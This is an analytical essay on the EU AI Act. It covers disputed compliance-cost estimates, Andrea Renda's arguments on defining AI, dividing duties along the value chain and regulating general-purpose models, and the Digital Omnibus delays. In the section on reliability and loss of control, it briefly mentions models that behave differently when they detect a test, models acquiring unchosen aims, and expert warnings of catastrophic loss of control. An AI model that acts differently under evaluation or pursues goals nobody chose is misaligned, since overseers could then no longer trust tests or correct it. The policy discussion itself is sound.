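In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the US think tank ITIF, published a far higher estimate. Mueller (2021) predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He added in the accompanying press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a small business with turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. He presented these figures as calculations from the Commission's own impact assessment, but they came from the support study.

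CEPS published a reply that September. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the researchers inferred that Mueller had multiplied 17% by the highest forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The numbers bear this out, since the study's yearly costs for that case add up to €31.3 billion. CEPS objected that most AI would not be high-risk and that Mueller had ignored business as usual. The Commission made the same two objections to Tech Monitor, a technology news site. (The site reported that the Commission had requested the support study from the European Investment Bank, but the title page names only CEPS, ICF and Wavestone as the authors' organisations.)

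Mueller replied that the sectors with high-risk uses make up 35% of the European economy and that the Commission's figure of 10% was arbitrary. Readers can use the study's yearly figures to see how much each assumption matters.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | EU cost 2021–25, no business as usual | With business as usual |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Mueller's total) | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
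| 35% (Mueller's reply) | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 10% (the study) | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

The share of high-risk systems affects the total cost far more than business as usual does. Mueller's total is wrong even by his own reasoning, which implies a share of 35% and so a total about a third as large. Even 35% is too high, because the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, CEPS pointed out that the proposal covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not all school software. Mueller was right, however, that 10% was an assumption. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the real share was unknown, and CEPS conceded in its reply that other researchers could reasonably dispute the 10% figure.

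On business as usual, Mueller argued that if companies already did what the law required, the law would be unnecessary. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. The Commission's argument is better, since a law can be useful for the minority of firms that cut corners and still cost the others little.

CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure was weaker. It wrote that the study's numbers were "actually different" and that Mueller had probably just added €330,000 and €71,400. But the study also adds them, and gives €401,450 as the highest first-year cost for a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system. Mueller's mistake was to apply that figure to a small business, which Tech Monitor defined as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. The study's maximum for a firm with 50 employees is €319,000. The Commission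 also objected that Cobbaert's example came from medical devices and that few firms would have to start from nothing.

The predicted 20% fall in investment does not come from the study, which does not estimate lost investment. A fall that large is also hard to reconcile with a narrow law. If 10% of AI is high-risk and companies abandoned every such project, total investment would fall by only 10%, unless the law also deterred them from investing in AI that it barely regulates.

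In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised the Commission's analysis and commented on Mueller's. They concentrated on individual organisations and left the effect on the wider economy for later work.

### What the study could not cover

Renda and colleagues left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which they found could range from €250 to €1,600 an hour. Companies had told them these fees were an important part of the cost, especially for small firms without their own experts. They also did not estimate the sales a company loses while waiting for certification. They called it "almost futile" to estimate one-off costs before anyone had defined the requirements and testing procedures. All of these omissions make the estimates too low.

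It was also unclear who would pay when one company builds a product on another company's AI. This question has become more important with general-purpose models. The study doesn't estimate compliance costs for these models because the rules for them came later. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated them separately while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, and compared them with the total investment needed to build such a model.

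### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties, so companies do not yet have to pay most of the costs the study estimated. They can report what they spend preparing, but most of the recent figures are forecasts.

Some of these reuse the 2021 numbers. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the technology industry lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, writes that a firm with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. The lower figure is the support study's maximum for a firm of that size without a quality management system, but the article is about manufacturers of machines and medical devices, which usually have one. The higher figure comes from the German AI Association, and half of it is an annual operating cost rather than an initial one. Bonefeld-Dahl also repeats the claim that AI investment could fall by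 20%.

She does describe one concrete case, in which a manufacturer developed an AI camera to distinguish people from the animals that kept setting off its safety barriers at night and stopping production. The manufacturer abandoned the project after assessing what the AI Act would require. This is an anecdote from a lobby group, but it describes the kind of loss the study did not try to measure.

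An analysis published on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform is closer to the support study's range for small firms. It estimates that compliance would cost a small or medium-sized firm €301,200 in one scenario, and €229,444 if the firm uses publicly funded testing centres and advice. Another scenario, which calculates the cost as a share of the AI market, gives about €4 million, so the result depends heavily on the method.

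There are also signs that the Commission's estimate was too low. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that compliance has been more burdensome than expected because technical standards and guidance were missing and governments were late in designating authorities. In *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy brief from October 2025, companies with high-risk systems said they had difficulty getting the information they needed, particularly when they built on open-source models.

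When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it expected simpler duties for smaller companies, including lighter documentation, to save at least €225 million a year, Eunews (2025) reported. In 2021 it had estimated the entire cost of compliance at no more than €500 million. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but lighter duties for smaller companies alone are unlikely to save nearly half of the original maximum, so the Commission probably now expects the Act to cost more than it estimated in 2021.

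## Renda's positions on the AI Act, general-purpose models and risk

Renda argued publicly for several changes to the Commission's 2021 proposal while Parliament and the Council were rewriting it. He made his most detailed arguments in two papers with Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Neither paper indicates who wrote which part.

### How broadly to define AI

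The Act's rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets its definition of AI. The 2021 proposal defined AI broadly and listed the relevant techniques in an annex. The Council preferred a narrower definition, limited to systems that "infer" how to complete a task and have "elements of autonomy", which would have covered mainly machine learning. Renda and Engler argued for the broad definition in *What's in a name?* (2023).

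Their main premise was that the harm does not depend on the mathematics a system uses. If nobody discloses how it works, a simple statistical formula is as opaque as a neural network to a person rejected by it, and examples of racial and gender bias in computer programs go back to the 1970s. They also expected companies to exploit a narrow definition of AI. A developer could train a machine learning model, translate the result into step-by-step code and claim that the law did not apply. Because many products combine techniques, a narrow definition might also require a firm to assess one part of its software and not another. A broad definition would be easier to keep up to date, because the Commission could add new techniques to the annex without reopening the law.

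Grady (2023) had made the opposite case the month before in *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral*. He worked for ITIF, the think tank behind the €31 billion cost estimate. He argued that the broad definition penalised technologies that pose no new risks, and that the Act should cover only approaches that create significant challenges.

Renda and Engler answered this type of objection by saying that most AI would face no requirements, because the annex and the risk tiers would both filter it out. The annex was a weak filter, since it included statistical methods in general, so the risk tiers do most of the filtering. Renda and Engler cited the Commission's claim that less than 10% of systems would be high-risk, though that share was an assumption. Their answer is still better than the objection. A spreadsheet formula that forecasts ice cream sales needs no special rules, and the risk tiers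 already exempt it, but the same formula deserves scrutiny if a bank uses it to refuse loans.

They conceded that the tiers might catch trivial uses and that the requirements did not fit every sector. To address this, they wanted a well-resourced AI Office to work with sector regulators and outside experts to specify which techniques and applications count as high-risk in each field. The office would also help adapt the requirements, so that the work did not fall entirely to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The drawback is that companies would have to wait for these decisions to learn what they had to do.

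The adopted definition is a compromise that stays close to the OECD's, which Renda and Engler had recommended as a model, but keeps the Council's condition that a system must infer how to produce its output. The preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a points system that a person devised to rank job applicants could escape the Act. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *What is AI?*, calls the definition "somewhat elusive". Another law firm, Linklaters, says in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* that the Commission's guidelines leave a large grey area, but that this may not matter much because the main duties cover a few narrow categories, and the sophisticated technology used there will usually count as AI. This reasoning is weaker for simple software, which was Renda and Engler's concern.

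The Commission did set up an AI Office, but mainly to supervise general-purpose models. It asked CEN and CENELEC to write the technical standards, and their delays were one reason for postponing the obligations for high-risk systems.

### Who should carry which duty

*Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) examined how the Act should divide duties among the companies that build and use an AI system. It was published in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped fund the paper, and CEPS tested the analysis in two expert workshops.

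The AI Act proposal assumed that one company, the provider, develops a system and sells it to another, the user. Providers would carry nearly all the duties. Engler and Renda described seven common arrangements, several of which do not fit this assumption.

| Arrangement | Example | Who is responsible under the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A firm builds AI for itself | Warehouse software that assigns tasks | The firm |
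| A contractor builds it for a client | Fraud detection inside a bank's software | The bank, which may not fully understand the system |
| A developer sells access but keeps the model | Facial recognition app | The developer, unless a client puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use |
| A vendor sells code, and the buyer adds the data | Software for setting college tuition | Probably the vendor, which never sees the data |
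| A product keeps learning after sale | Warehouse robots | The vendor, unless the buyer's data changes the product substantially |
| A second firm retrains the model | Chatbot adapted for insurance | Either firm, or both |
| A firm combines several systems | Software that monitors students during exams | The firm that combines them, and sometimes the original developers |

Under the proposal, a buyer who made a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system would become its provider. But the original provider would decide in its own conformity assessment which changes counted as substantial, so it could influence when its duties passed to the buyer.

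Engler and Renda allocated duties using the principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out in 1970. It places responsibility on whoever can most effectively spot and reduce a risk. With AI, often no single company is best placed to do this. If a bank uses another firm's language model to assess loan applicants, the developer knows how it trained the model, while the bank knows who the applicants are and what happens to them. Engler and Renda concluded that the two must share information and that the division of duties should vary with the arrangement.

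Engler and Renda applied this to general-purpose models, which the proposal left almost entirely unregulated because they have no single intended purpose. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed applying many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might become part of a high-risk one. This would have covered nearly all general-purpose systems, except those from small and medium-sized developers, which would be exempt. Engler and Renda objected that no developer could foresee every use, let alone assess each one in advance.

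They preferred what they called "soft commitments", such as a voluntary code of conduct. The label is misleading, since they also suggested requiring developers to state the uses they envisaged and to keep working with their business customers after a product went on sale. They wanted the Act to discourage firms from building high-risk products on models available to them only through an API, which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs online. Such a firm cannot inspect the model and has to pay for every test.

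Members of Parliament and some governments wanted the original developers to carry more of the burden, because they are often large technology companies with more money and knowledge than their customers. This is a good argument against relying on a voluntary code, since a start-up has little power to make a large company hand over information. Engler and Renda acknowledged the imbalance but left open whether the market would solve it or regulators would have to step in.

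They also wanted to exempt the release of open-source models, arguing that anyone can examine them and that whoever puts them to a high-risk use would still have to comply. Engler had published a solo article on the subject a month earlier, so this recommendation may owe more to him than to Renda. Its weakness is that a developer can cut off an API customer who misuses a model but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Engler and Renda noted this difference when they discussed the French proposal but did not weigh it in their recommendation.

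The final Act matches some of the six recommendations.

| Recommendation in 2022 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Discourage API access for high-risk uses | No such rule |
| Soft commitments for model developers | Binding duties, plus a voluntary code of practice |
| Discourage high-risk software sold with code but no data | No such rule |
| Exempt open-source releases | Partial exemption, which excludes high-risk systems and models with systemic risk |
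| Clarify who counts as the provider | More detailed rules in Article 25 |
| Adopt Parliament's proposed duties for users | Included in Article 26 |

The largest difference concerns general-purpose models. Articles 53 to 55 impose binding duties on their developers, and Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a straightforward way to start complying. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from August 2026 for new models and must wait until August 2027 for older ones.

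Article 25 requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on what information and help they will give. This is close to the cooperation Engler and Renda wanted. But the definition of substantial modification still depends partly on what the original provider planned for in its assessment. In June 2026 the Brussels think tank CERRE was still asking, in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, for clarification of when a modifier's new status creates work for others in the chain. According to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, Parliament officials later provisionally agreed during the Digital Omnibus negotiations to extend the cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to allow penalties for breaches.

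Renda returned to these models in *Generative AI and foundation models in the EU*, a CEPS report for the EESC that he wrote with Balland, Grabova and two others. They found that US companies dominate the market and recommended more investment, skills and regulatory clarity, as well as closer work with civil society. The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much Renda contributed. Euractiv interviewed him for a podcast during the negotiations and introduced him as someone who had worked on the Act "since its conception" and advised policymakers.

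### Reliability, disinformation and loss of control

There is little public evidence of what Renda contributed as co-chair of the OECD working group on AI risk. The OECD's profile of him lists only one article, which he published with Saurabh Mishra and Amin Aria in December 2023. They proposed applying reliability engineering to AI. Reliability engineers estimate how often and under what conditions a machine will fail, then try to make failures rarer or less harmful.

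Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute doubts that such methods transfer well. In a chapter of UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), he argues that safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants assume that engineers can fully specify a system and trace the causes of a failure, whereas the behaviour of AI emerges from training and depends on context. This is a serious problem for any method that certifies a model part by part, but less serious for failure statistics, which one can collect without understanding how a model works internally. But past failure rates are little guide to a disaster that has never happened, or to a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and monitor products after sale, but the Commission proposed this in 2021, well before the article.

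Renda has usually worried more about present harms. In *Europe's AI moment*, an August 2025 Funcas interview, he called disinformation "the number one risk" and mentioned Elon Musk's support for German parties that want to dismantle the EU. He feared that firms would automate entry-level work and later run short of experienced staff. He also criticised "so-so automation", which cuts costs but lowers quality, as when a chatbot replaces a competent service agent. The AI Act does little about these problems. It requires labels on deepfakes, but the EU regulates online platforms mainly through the Digital Services Act, and neither law aims to prevent job losses.

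Renda has said very little in public about AI escaping human control. His one direct comment appears to be in a short Euronews video, *AI isn't a threat if kept 'under control and public', expert says* (2026). A former Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Renda replied that it was "not the first time" people had built something that could do so, and that "stupid technology" could kill everyone too. He thought the main problem was that outsiders know too little about what happens inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he called for more audits and public research. He added that giving AI "powers we cannot control" would be a "very stupid way of programming" it.

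The comparison with older technology offers little reassurance, since humanity came close to nuclear war more than once. His last remark also assumes that people would hand over control deliberately. Developers train models instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so a model can acquire abilities or aims that nobody chose. On the day of Renda's comments, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance gradually and safely. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

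Renda's call for audits would make sense on either view, and the EU already has some of the necessary powers. The Act's preamble mentions problems of control among the systemic risks that developers must reduce. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

According to CEPS's research priorities, Renda's unit will study international frameworks for AI safety and how people can keep control of autonomous AI agents that act on their behalf.

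### Enforcement and public investment

Renda told Funcas that the AI Act was "a very difficult piece of legislation". He said lawmakers had to rewrite whole sections as the technology changed, while other countries were giving up on regulating AI. He thought the Act would be hard to copy elsewhere, but saw a chance that deregulation under Donald Trump would push companies and investors towards the more stable EU.

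Renda argued that regulation does not stop innovation if it is "properly written". He claimed that companies want better regulation, not less. This is only partly true. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that when the Commission consulted on the Digital Omnibus, smaller firms asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a CEPS member, asked for a higher computing threshold so that fewer models would face the systemic-risk rules, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

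Enforcement also depends on national authorities, many of which have never supervised AI. Renda spoke on a panel in Paris on 28 May 2025 about how authorities of different sizes should organise themselves and use their resources, according to UNESCO's programme, *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025). UNESCO's later summary of the panel recommends peer networks and mentions its own Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD (2025), attended a closed session of that network in Bangkok in June. UNESCO does not attribute any of the panel's points to Renda, but one of the ideas in the summary, that supervisors should use AI themselves, matches what he told Funcas three months later.

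Renda has consistently argued that Europe has to build AI as well as regulate it. He and the economist Pierre-Alexandre Balland made this case in *Forge ahead or fall behind* (2023), a paper they drafted for a Commission expert group to which both belonged. They compared 822 leading AI start-ups and found that US firms had received about 61% of the funding, Chinese firms 17% and EU firms 6%. Inventors in the EU accounted for 11% of AI patent applications. That the EU's share of patent applications was larger than its share of funding suggests that Europe lacks capital more than ideas, though patents are a poor measure of progress in software.

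Balland and Renda found that Europe's strengths in AI were concentrated in a few places. Start-ups in Paris had raised about as much money as those in Boston, and four regions (inner London and the areas around Paris, Eindhoven and Munich) produced over a quarter of European AI patent applications. But inventors mostly worked with others in their own country. Balland and Renda therefore called for an "Airbus moment", in which the EU would fund the strongest hubs, connect them to each other and to local industry, and give smaller firms access to supercomputers, data and skilled staff. They warned that without European AI, users would have to accept the cultural and ethical assumptions of foreign developers.

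The Airbus comparison has limits because aircraft designs last for decades, while AI models become outdated within months. A slow multinational programme could easily fund the wrong thing. Paying for computing and data that many firms can share, as the authors also suggested, would be less risky than backing one champion. *The AI Storm*, a November 2026 policy brief from CSDS, a research centre in Brussels, recommends a flexible strategy that prioritises Europe's industrial strengths but continues to invest in every layer of AI technology.

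By 2025 Renda was stressing Europe's dependence on the United States. He told Funcas that US companies supplied over 80% of Europe's cloud services and around 95% of the AI models it used. He considered complete technological independence impossible and wanted Europe to concentrate on its critical weaknesses, with a large EU programme for trustworthy AI in government, industry and science. He complained that most private money was going to military uses or "speculative AGI", while less than 1% of venture capital for AI went to sectors such as energy. CEPS has also worked on EuroStack, an initiative to develop European technology at every level, from chips and cloud services to software. CEPS plans to build on that work with research on economic security.

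### The Digital Omnibus and "responsible" simplification

The Digital Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties, which were due to apply in August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the Commission had wanted to let the duties start earlier if standards and guidance were ready, but that Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates for predictability. The amendment also bans further uses of AI, makes it easier to process personal data to detect bias and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

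Supporters argue that companies cannot reasonably comply before the standards exist. Critics answer that people lose protection in the meantime. *The AI Omnibus*, by the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, calls the amendment deregulation presented as simplification and argues that the EU should have focused on standards, guidance and enforcement.

CEPS's research priorities, in which Renda called for simplification that brings more than short-term relief, do not mention the Digital Omnibus. Neither he nor his colleagues appear to have published a detailed assessment of it or of the code of practice. One can still apply his standard to the Commission's own estimates. Niestadt reports that it expected the proposal to save up to €429.5 million a year. Of this, €222.75 million would come from no longer obliging companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, and between €68 million and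 €204 million from the delay. Only €2.5 million would come from extending small firms' simpler regime to somewhat larger ones. (The €225 million that Eunews attributed to simpler duties for smaller companies therefore seems to be almost entirely the saving on staff training.)

By these figures, most of the savings come from dropping or postponing duties, which looks more like regulatory relief than simplification. The delay is easier to defend than the change to staff training, because missing standards make compliance harder. Employees who do not understand a system, however, are unlikely to oversee it well. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical.

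CEPS's own plans for simplification are less drastic. Its researchers want to preserve social, environmental and consumer protection and avoid a patchwork of national rules. They also propose an open-source AI system for EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, to help officials draft better laws.
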